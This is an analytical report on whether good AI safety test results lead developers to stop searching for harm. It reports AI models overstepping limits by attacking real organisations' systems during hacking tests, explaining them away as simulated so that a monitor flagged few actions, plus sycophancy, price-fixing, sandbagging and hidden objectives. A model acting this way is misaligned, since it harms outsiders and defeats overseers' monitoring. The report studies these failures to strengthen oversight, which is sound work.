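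These findings are more consistent than they first appear. The line that made Fable 5.2 more honest revealed both that there was a test and that it measured behaviour, a strong hint about what a good result would be. A model may behave well when it believes someone is checking its conduct, but do whatever wins when it believes they are checking its skill. If so, a developer who wants to correct a score needs to know what the model thought the test was for, as well as how often it recognised one.

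A test may partly cause the bad behaviour it finds, but dismissing the behaviour for that reason would be risky. After the incident in July, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people it was attacking were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

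### Whether a deceptive model would produce the same report

In 2025, a critic who had read Anthropic's long system card for the Claude 4 models suspected that a company would publish a very similar report if it had built a deceptive model and wrongly believed it had checked the model properly. If so, a clean report would be no evidence against deception.

The critic also worried that a company could run the same tests on successive versions of a model and use the results to guide training until most of them were good. The released version would then be bound to pass, but it may have learned to behave only in situations like the tests. Manheim and colleagues make the same complaint about audits that a company can repeat until it passes.

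People who had worked on the assessment replied that they had never meant it to prove the model safe. Anthropic's case for release was that the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The people who worked on the assessment had also varied their methods instead of training against a fixed set of tests, and they thought a deceptive model would probably have slipped up, for instance in an earlier version or in the most realistic scenarios.

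Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it. So testing exposed deception in at least one model version. But Apollo did not test the version that Anthropic released, and catching a clumsy model is weak evidence that testing would catch a more capable one.

The argument that models are too weak to be dangerous has held up less well. METR could not establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities, and the August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that "models might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe" and that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company thinks. As models become more capable, developers have to rely more on evidence of good behaviour, and the 2025 objection applies to that evidence.

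One defender of the assessment also said that Anthropic's team, roughly, continued the assessment until it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to justify delaying the launch. This resembles the earlier rule for buying another review, with the delay counted as part of the cost. It has the same weakness, since much of the harm from a missed problem would fall on people outside the company.

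By November 2026 Anthropic was itself urging caution about test scores. Its *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design, run and report such tests, and warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Anthropic explains that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model did better on a set of tests that someone built. The guidance also argues for testing because the results help Anthropic decide which safeguards a model needs and where to direct its next safety research. Results used this way lead to further work. The 2025 objection doesn't refute this case for testing, because a test that would miss a skilled deceiver can still find plenty of ordinary faults.

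### Predictions from the earlier evidence

#### Less searching beyond the standard tests

The developers in the code-review experiment worked just as long when they had an automated review, but mostly on the lines it had flagged. If frontier developers respond to evaluation results in the same way, they will put in as much total effort after a model does well, but spend less time on risks outside the standard tests. A researcher could check this by comparing models that cleared a threshold comfortably with models that only just cleared it. For each model, the researcher could count the new kinds of scenario the team then tried, the transcripts people read in full and the outside experts the team consulted.

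Frontier developers seldom get a clean pass, unlike the organizations in the earlier settings. Their system cards mix good results with bad ones, and Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report on schedule however well its models score. Mixed results and scheduled reporting should make developers less likely to relax their search for harm after a good evaluation, although competition should push the other way because extra searching delays a product.

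The August report disclosed a failure that safety tests can miss. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Testing how well a classifier resists attack will not reveal that it is switched off for some users. But nothing public suggests that good test results made anyone less watchful, and the same failure could have happened at a company that ran no tests.

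A better opportunity to test the prediction has just arisen. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards, and in February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as much as all of them combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* announced in October that it had met the goal, based on an April-to-September comparison of an automated system with the payments programme for its biological-weapons classifiers. If Anthropic now scales back the programme, that will be crowding out in the strict sense. It might also be a good decision, depending on whether outsiders still find attacks that the automated system misses. Comparing the two totals would not settle that, because the system could find more attacks overall and still miss the same kind every time.

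#### Serious problems come to light through outsiders

HireVue examined its human review rates because of an outside audit, and some New York employers gave auditors full access only after a bad first result. If frontier developers behave similarly, events outside their routine testing will prompt most of their important discoveries about their own models. A researcher could test this prediction by listing the serious faults that developers disclosed in a given year and recording who noticed each one first. The prediction would be wrong if the developers' own scheduled tests found most of those faults.

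There are reasons to expect it to fail. Frontier developers publish many unflattering findings about their own models, whereas the New York employers mostly published nothing. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical about Risk Reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report contained alarming information the company did not have to disclose. Outsiders also usually have less access than the developer's staff. But a great many people use these models and can notice problems that tests missed, as in 2025, when users' complaints about flattery led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o.

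The 2026 security incidents suggest that the prediction needs refining. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them partly to two faults in the models' behaviour. Anthropic had already found both in its own testing and described them in earlier system cards. But it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" only in August, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. An outside event may matter less for discovering a fault than for persuading a company to take it seriously. Researchers should therefore record when the developer first documented each fault and when the fault first changed a decision or a risk rating.

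#### Weaker effects among experts

In the Delft study, the most experienced participants were less likely than the novices to take a toolkit's results at face value. Frontier laboratories employ specialists in these tests and follow up an audit score with other methods, such as examining a model's internal activity. If experience explains the difference among the Delft participants, a good score should do less to reduce the search for harm at these companies than at an ordinary employer using a fairness toolkit.

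Specialists understand the audit's limits, but their expertise may not inform the decisions that depend on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate, and customers see a phrase such as "most aligned model to date". Rakova and colleagues' interviews suggest that what managers reward can matter more than what analysts believe. A good score can also mislead specialists, as the near-miss with Fable 5.2's cheating showed. Models may also become better at explaining away their own faults, in which case experience reading older transcripts could be a poor guide.

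A laboratory could test, with few resources, whether an automated judge's scores affect how well its own staff find problems. It would give reviewers with different amounts of experience a set of transcripts with known problems, including some that the judge model had scored as harmless. Half of the reviewers, chosen at random, would see the judge's scores before reading, and the others would see none. If experts who saw a good score found as many problems as experts who saw no score, the laboratory would have evidence that good scores don't make its experts less careful, though it would still need to find out whether the same is true of their managers.

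## Cases in which frontier testing missed harm

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that had done well in the company's tests, then withdrew it within a week. In July 2026 Anthropic found that its models had broken into real organizations' computers during hacking tests. No one had noticed the break-ins when they happened, in some cases months earlier. Both companies have described what their tests showed and how the problems came to light. These accounts are the best public evidence on whether the predictions about frontier developers hold, though each company was explaining its own mistake and chose what to include.

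### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

The update changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, but it also agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that came before the release:

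| Check | What OpenAI learned |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Results generally looked good |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | These mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and none tracked sycophancy |
| A trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some testers said the model felt slightly off |

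The testers did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The company had to weigh good metrics against the testers' vague unease. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

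The user trial was a weaker check than it looked because it relied partly on the same kind of rating used to train the model. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It believes this probably made the model more agreeable, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI then released the model because users in the trial approved of it, but a trial that relied partly on users' approval was likely to miss that the model had become too agreeable.

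Of all the published cases, this one comes closest to an example of good test scores ending an inquiry. The experts had already done their testing, but the scores may have stopped anyone from asking them what felt off and looking for more examples. OpenAI describes the choice as launching the update or withholding it, but it could also have delayed the launch briefly to investigate.

The decision may also look worse in hindsight than it was. If testers say that most new models feel slightly off, and most turn out fine, the remark gave OpenAI little reason to wait. OpenAI ignored a strong warning if such remarks are rare, but it has not published how often testers make them.

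OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and watched usage and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

A few days later, OpenAI said it would start treating faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if nobody could measure them precisely and the user trial looked good. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and made-up facts mostly to track progress, and they had not stopped launches. The company also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early and give direct feedback. A sycophancy test adds coverage of only one kind of harm.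 Letting a tester's judgement block a launch could matter more, because it might also catch faults nobody has written a test for.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

#### How the incidents came to light

Anthropic tests how well its models can hack to learn what safeguards they need. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of information, called the flag. In some exercises built by Irregular, an outside company, Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Some models went onto the internet while looking for the flag and attacked real systems.

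Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a longer assessment that Anthropic published in September give the order of events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside party's system, and nobody notices |
| April | The earliest of three further incidents takes place |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
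| July 23 | Anthropic starts reviewing its own transcripts and halts its hacking tests the same day |
| July 24 | An automated scan of about 141,000 runs has turned up three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and tries to reach the three affected organizations |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its first account |
| August | While assembling transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator, Anthropic finds a set that the scan had missed, and the January incident is in it |
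| September 9 | Anthropic discloses the January incident, after a scan of about 481 million transcripts has found nothing else as severe |

The two organizations Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not detected the intrusions either. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the transcripts could have stayed unread for much longer.

For the July scan, Anthropic used an AI agent to search for runs in which a model might have reached the internet, but the agent overlooked some of them. The scan missed the January transcript because it was not among the runs collected for review, not because a reviewer wrongly judged it harmless. An outsider who read on July 30 that Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs would naturally have assumed that these were all the relevant ones.

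The September scan was much broader and included non-hacking tests, training tasks and the logs of models working as assistants to other models. Software first searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents again. That is reassuring but not conclusive, since a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Automated searches had also found these four before, so they were probably easier to spot than any that remain.

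#### Why nobody had noticed

The models left plenty of evidence. In one of the April-to-July incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that it had found a real website, then downloaded and altered user records. Anyone who read that far would have seen the problem, but the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the flagged part of this one began after more than 1,800 actions.

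Anthropic said in August that it had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find events as rare as the three incidents in the July scan, which involved six of the 141,006 runs. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of picking at least one of the six, rising to about 47% for a random 10%.

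The scores would not have helped, and may even have been misleading. A capture-the-flag score records whether the model found the flag, and a low score suggests that the model is a less dangerous hacker. At least three of the incidents seem to have ended without the flag, so they would have looked like harmless failures from the scores alone. Opus 4.7 lost access to the system it was attacking and gave up, Claude Mythos 5 ran out of time, and the early version of Opus 4.6 used up its budget.

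None of this shows that good scores made Anthropic's staff less careful. They may have skipped the transcripts because there were too many, or because they trusted the test environment to be sealed. Anthropic's explanation is closer to the second, since it says it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. If that is right, the false assurance came from a belief about the test environment rather than from a test result.

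#### What the pre-release audits had found

Anthropic also audits its models' behavior before release, but it wrote in September that this auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Its system cards had already reported milder cases, including one in which Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way into fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. But Anthropic had never given its models a hacking exercise that could not be solved within its permitted scope and that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world.

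When Anthropic built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These figures probably overstate how often the models would do this elsewhere, because the auditor model was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the simulation may have looked fake. Even so, the wide gap between Mythos 5 and its successors suggests that the audit had missed the problem because its scenarios covered too little, and running more of them would probably not have revealed it.

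The older tests had given a faint signal. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with practice tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a job. The version without those tasks scored slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now says that leaving the tasks out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

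OpenAI and Anthropic both chose the version of their model that people enjoyed using, despite a warning. OpenAI set aside its experts' unease because the test results were good, and Anthropic set aside a slightly worse result because its employees preferred the model. Neither warning looked strong enough to justify giving up the preferred version, and a passing or near-passing test result made it easier not to investigate further.

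#### How Anthropic's reading of the incidents changed

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its models had been looking for a flag on what they were told was a closed network, and they described the real systems they found as part of the simulation. Anthropic called this interpretation "arguably" reasonable but criticized the lengths to which Mythos 5 had gone to publish a malicious software package. It was somewhat reassured that its newest model, an internal research version, had stopped when it identified its target as real.

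By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue, and that they were reckless. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. Three experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript help to explain the change:

- Researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident, on its own, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.
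- They replayed a key moment with added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 said that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went outside its permitted scope about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays.
- They inserted a line stating outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet. Mythos 5 then never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

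The research model may have stopped attacking only by chance. When Anthropic replayed its transcript from intermediate points, the model usually carried on attacking.

These experiments have weaknesses. The researchers edited the transcripts and used other models to classify many of the answers. They also replayed the run only from partway through, so some of the misbehaviour may have carried over from earlier steps. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake about where it was. Anthropic already had a plausible explanation in July. Had it stopped investigating then, it would have had good reason to seal its test environments but much less reason to test for biased reasoning.

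The same explanation can also mislead automated monitors. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, built mainly to detect sabotage, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's statements that everything was simulated. With the model's reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

METR agreed to investigate the four incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides could extend. It appears not to have published its findings by early December. None of METR's other recent reports independently investigates these incidents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) is about OpenAI's incident, in which agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's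 Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on Anthropic's August report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concerns the speed of research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other developers, a reason that should apply less to an account of what went wrong in a hacking test.

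### When an alarm led people to investigate

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, noticed a similar problem within days. AISI's *Incident Report* says that on July 28, 2026, the institute's security team detected unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine hacking test. Staff investigated and found that some of the models had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

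The tests had started only on July 25. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI ran seven models through 122 attempts and identified 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. If both counts use the same definition, the other six models had one affected run among their 79.

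AISI found the problem by monitoring the network, not from a score, so it had a second source of evidence with different coverage. Anthropic's hacking tests lacked comparable monitoring. Detection took about three days at AISI, up to three months for the incidents that Anthropic found in July, and about seven months for the one in January. AISI had also deliberately given the models internet access, so it may have had more reason to watch what they sent. It told The Record that its design choices had partly enabled the incident, but that it had not anticipated behaviour this severe.

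One alarm led AISI to publish findings on August 4 and a further report in October alongside Anthropic's study of the same transcripts.

Anthropic's checks on its training tasks are a clearer example of automated flags leading people to investigate. A model learns partly by attempting many practice tasks, and if it can cheat on a task, training may teach it to cheat. Anthropic built an automated system to review these tasks, and a person decided what to do about each one it flagged. By spring 2026, teams were producing tasks faster than the system and its reviewers could check them. In April the company stopped changing its tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as cheating or broken instructions, and put them back only after fixing them.

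Reviewers may not investigate a flag carefully. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. It is now making flags harder to dismiss and trying to make them more accurate. These changes complement each other because reviewers who see many false alarms have good reason to check later flags quickly.

Organizations sometimes keep looking for harm even when nothing has alarmed them. Before Anthropic let its staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely as an agent, it ran a new 24-hour review of the model's alignment. It went ahead after the review but kept monitoring the model's internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour emerged only during this monitoring. The review had missed it; a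 one-day test could not reproduce long tasks on a live network.

### How the cases compare with the predictions

These cases give limited support to the prediction that a good result narrows the search for harm. OpenAI gave good test results more weight than an observation from outside the standard tests. At Anthropic, people left most transcripts unread, but nothing published suggests that they would have read more if the scores had been worse. The hacking exercises also had no pass mark. They measured ability, as did the software tasks that METR gave Mythos 5 before its release. Based on those tasks, background trends and information from Anthropic, METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement did not address whether the model would attack a stranger's computer.

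There is better evidence that organizations search more widely after a bad result. After the January incident was discovered, Anthropic expanded its scan from 141,000 transcripts to 481 million. Some New York employers had also opened up their data after an auditor's first results looked bad. These cases are consistent with organizations searching hardest when they already know there is something to find, but they don't show whether a clean result makes organizations search less than they would with no result.

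Outsiders mattered a great deal, though not quite as predicted. Anthropic's own staff and software found all four of its incidents, but OpenAI's disclosure in July and METR's need for transcripts in August gave the company reason to look. METR's request exposed a gap in Anthropic's review before METR had read any of the transcripts. At OpenAI, staff had sensed a problem before the release, but the company acted only after it saw how the model behaved with the public.

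The prediction that experts would be less affected fits these cases worst. OpenAI's experienced testers noticed something, but they did not make the final decision. Anthropic's specialists initially accepted the models' own explanation for attacking real systems, much as some Delft participants had accepted whatever a toolkit reported. Expertise seems to have helped more on review than at first, since the specialists corrected themselves within six weeks, which an ordinary employer with a fairness toolkit might never have done.

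The evidence here comes from a handful of cases, most of which became public because something had gone wrong. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. A fair sample would also include releases in which staff relaxed after a good score and no harm followed, and releases in which staff kept looking despite a good score and quietly fixed a fault, but neither kind leaves a public record.

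There is also no record of what staff would have done without the scores. The closest is OpenAI's statement that positive signals from users decided whether to launch. Without the user trial, OpenAI might have given more weight to the testers' unease. But it had already released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and it might well have launched this one anyway.

The companies could answer part of the question from their own logs, if these record who opened which transcripts. Anthropic, for example, could check whether its staff were less likely to open a transcript when the model had failed to find the flag. If so, the scores would have drawn their attention away from some of the runs that mattered most.

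## Ways to keep investigation going after a pass

An organization can guard against ending its search for harm too early even if it doesn't know how often a pass makes its staff relax. It can measure what its test misses, pay for some investigation whatever the score, report the limits of each result, and let outsiders search. There is decent evidence that such measures uncover problems the test missed. Nobody appears to have measured whether they change how hard an organization looks after a pass.

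### Planting faults to measure the test

A team can estimate its test's detection rate by copying a system many times, putting a known fault into each copy and counting how many the test flags. If it flags 12 of 30, the estimated detection rate is 40%, although with so few copies the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 58%. An organization that believed its test caught 90% of harmful systems could correct that belief even with this rough estimate.

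The correction works only if someone plants faults the software wasn't built to measure, because a developer that plants only familiar kinds will get the same 90% result.

An auditing game tests a whole investigation by having one group of researchers hide a flaw in a model for other groups to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit known errors in the software that graded its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this, and three worked out the hidden objective. The fourth team failed. It could only send the model messages, and couldn't see its training data or internal workings. One failure could be bad luck, but it suggests that outside auditors might pass a flawed model because their access is restricted.

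*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI agent playing the same game alone identified the objective in 13% of attempts, and that pooling many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. Current agents are much more capable, so these rates are probably out of date. But they make it possible to calculate how much a clean investigation should lower suspicion, which few audits allow. If the chance of a hidden objective was 20% beforehand, and the agent never raises a false alarm, one clean investigation at a 13% detection rate lowers that chance only to about 18%.

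Skilled auditors can miss problems too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team that included researchers from the UK's AISI trained some of five models to hide their abilities during tests. The auditors opposing them could not reliably tell which ones.

These games probably overstate how much a company's staff would find in ordinary work. Players know that there may be a flaw and have little else to do that week, whereas an employee with a good score and a launch date has reasons to stop looking. A company could measure everyday vigilance by adding a few altered transcripts to its normal review queue. It would have to warn reviewers that it sometimes does this, keep a list of the fakes and remove them afterwards. The results would still apply only to the kinds of fault the company thought to plant.

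### Comparing two searches

Real faults can also reveal how much a search has missed, if two groups look for them separately. Ecologists use this method to count fish. Suppose software finds 40 faults in a system, people find 30, and 20 are on both lists. The people found 20 of the software's 40, or half. If they find half of all faults, then their 30 must be half of the total, which is 60. In symbols,

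$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers each search found and $m$ is the number they share. Together they found 50 different faults, so about 10 remain. That figure is uncertain even when the method's assumptions hold. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 70, which leaves somewhere between none and 20 still to find.

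The main assumption is that a fault found by one search is no more likely than any other fault to be found by the second. In practice, some faults are easy for both searches to find and others are hard for both, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the system had another 40 faults that neither the software nor the people could recognise, the lists would not change and the estimate would still be 60, but the true total would be 100. Two toolkits that both compare error rates would miss nearly all the same faults, so a toolkit and interviews with rejected applicants would make a better pair.

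The estimate can also be too high. False alarms lengthen one list without adding to the overlap, so someone has to confirm each fault before counting it. If the company repairs the faults the software found before people start looking, those people cannot find them again, and the overlap shrinks regardless of how many faults remain.

In the comparison that Anthropic announced in October 2026, its automated system did at least as well as paid outsiders at finding ways around its biological-weapons classifiers. To decide whether to keep both, Anthropic would also need to know the overlap. Here are two invented outcomes in which the system wins by the same margin:

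| | Small overlap | Large overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the automated system | 60 | 60 |
| Found by outsiders | 40 | 40 |
| Found by both | 6 | 30 |
| Found only by outsiders | 34 | 10 |
| Estimated total | 400 | 80 |
| Estimated number still unfound | 306 | 10 |

Ending the payments would be reckless if the overlap were the small one, because most of what outsiders found would be new and hundreds of weaknesses would probably remain. Anthropic might reasonably spend some of the money elsewhere if the overlap were the large one. It could publish the size of the overlap without describing any of the attacks.

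### Reviews that go ahead whatever the score

An organization that audits many systems can randomly select some of the systems that pass and investigate them thoroughly. In the earlier example, 840 of 1,000 systems passed, and each further review cost $50,000 and found 70% of the remaining harms. Reviewing 100 of the 840 would cost $5 million. If the test detected 90% of harmful systems, those reviews should find harm in about two of them. If it detected only 40%, they should find harm in about ten. An organization that expected two and found ten would have good reason, under the stopping rule, to review the other 740.

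The selection of passed systems to recheck has to be random. If managers choose, they may pick systems that only just passed, or ones they are sure about, and neither choice would show how reliable a typical pass is. Random selection also means no team can count on a pass to end scrutiny of its system. The reforms that made Gujarat's auditors more honest included rechecks of randomly chosen readings.

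A frontier developer releases too few models for this, but it can draw transcripts at random and require someone to read them in full. If a reader finds no problem in 300 random transcripts, the developer can be about 95% confident that the problem occurs in fewer than 1% of all transcripts. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, people would have to read about 30,000 without finding the problem. Random reading can therefore catch common faults and misleading scores, but finding break-ins as rare as those in Anthropic's hacking tests requires a targeted search.

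OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example of how much a score can mislead. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given level of reliability. The initial estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts, and when those successes weren't counted, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

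In the other case, Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might lead its developer to block its release or make it unlearn something. The model answered almost every question correctly, which was reassuring. But in 52% of samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison condition, so anyone who had only the score would have trusted the result too much.

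Reviewers should also read transcripts of failed runs. The GPT-5.4 reviewers checked the model's successes for cheating, which is a natural place to look, but most of Anthropic's break-ins seem to have happened in failed runs. Reviewers who read only successful runs would have missed those. Reviewers also shouldn't see the score until they have written down what they noticed.

Before the test results arrive, managers can also set aside hours or money to look for harms the test doesn't cover. If they wait, they will have to weigh each further day of searching against a launch that everyone now expects. Anthropic's Risk Reports are somewhat similar, since they appear on a schedule whatever the scores. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about the danger of models automating AI research. METR then published a second version of its review that took account of planned changes,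 and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. So the review led Anthropic to plan changes, at least to its written case, although no failed test had triggered the review.

A reserved budget can become a formality. Teams may spend it on the easiest questions, or a manager may cancel it in the last week before a release. Surgical teams ticked off checklist items they had not carried out, and employees could similarly mark transcripts as reviewed when they had barely opened them. An organization would be better protected if it logged what reviewers opened, planted a few problems in the sample, and required anyone who cancelled a review to sign a written explanation.

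### Reporting limits with the result

Most people who rely on an audit never see how it was done, so they need the limits of a pass stated beside the result. For a hiring system, a useful report might read: "Selection rates by sex and race stayed within a threshold that the vendor chose. We did not test for effects on disabled or older applicants. In trials with planted faults, this test found 40% of them." A manager who reads that has a reason to ask about the 60% the test missed, and a critic can see which effects to investigate first.

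OpenAI asks outside evaluators to state what claim a test supports, which system they tested, how much computing and how many attempts they allowed, and how they checked for cheating, refusals and broken tasks. It also asks them to describe the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry. These details can greatly change the result. When AISI raised a model's budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. If a model looks harmless on the smaller budget, OpenAI's advice implies that the evaluator should call the score a lower bound on the model's ability.

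The international network of government AI evaluation bodies has published similar advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a contribution from Canada's innovation department (ISED). The paper recommends that evaluators explain a test's purpose, methods and limits, say how far people checked any automated scoring, disclose conflicts of interest, and give a confidence interval with almost every score. For example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right might score anywhere from 74% to 89% on similar questions, so a rival model's 87% may not be a real improvement.

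Neither document tells evaluators to report what share of planted faults they detected or who chose the passing threshold, though ISED's request for conflicts of interest comes close to covering the threshold. OpenAI also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment. This gap is serious because Anthropic's audits before release gave it no warning of misaligned behaviour.

Evaluators have good reasons to keep some things secret. If they publish test questions, later models may train on the answers, and a full account of a successful attack would help attackers. ISED suggests that evaluators describe how they built and checked a dataset when they cannot release it, and that they give governments or other trusted bodies more detail than the public. A company can also use these reasons to hide embarrassing results, so somebody outside the company should see the full report.

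Readers may miss an audit's limits even when they are well reported, as could easily have happened with the pymetrics audit. Putting the detection rate in the same sentence as the pass would make the rate harder to leave out, though a marketing department could still do so. No one seems to have tested whether managers who see the limits approve more investigation than managers who see only the word "pass".

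### Giving outsiders access

Outsiders can ask questions that nobody inside has thought to ask or wants answered. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) give the example of the US standards agency NIST, which tested facial recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them only after an outside audit called Gender Shades, and found that some people, including African Americans and Asians, were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. NIST is independent of the companies that make the software, but that alone did not ensure that its tests covered enough.

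Until recently, outside testers of frontier models mostly saw a model shortly before release. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave several groups early versions of the model and let them test for abilities such as hacking and deception with their own methods. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing shortly before release is too late. A model can do damage while staff use it internally, and much of the risk depends on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by questioning a finished model. Apollo says testing the final version could not have caught the model behaviour behind OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo now does embedded evaluation itself, so it benefits if developers agree, but Anthropic's break-ins also involved faults in test environments that no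 examination of the finished model would have revealed.

#### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies began letting evaluators work inside their offices in late 2026. Anthropic started with METR in October. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16. The terms differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
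|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices, with tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing or internal use | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | One report, with no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
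| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed in advance, though Anthropic decides what falls within them | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, at OpenAI's request |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the arrangement. According to a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic can redact material including customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures, and METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

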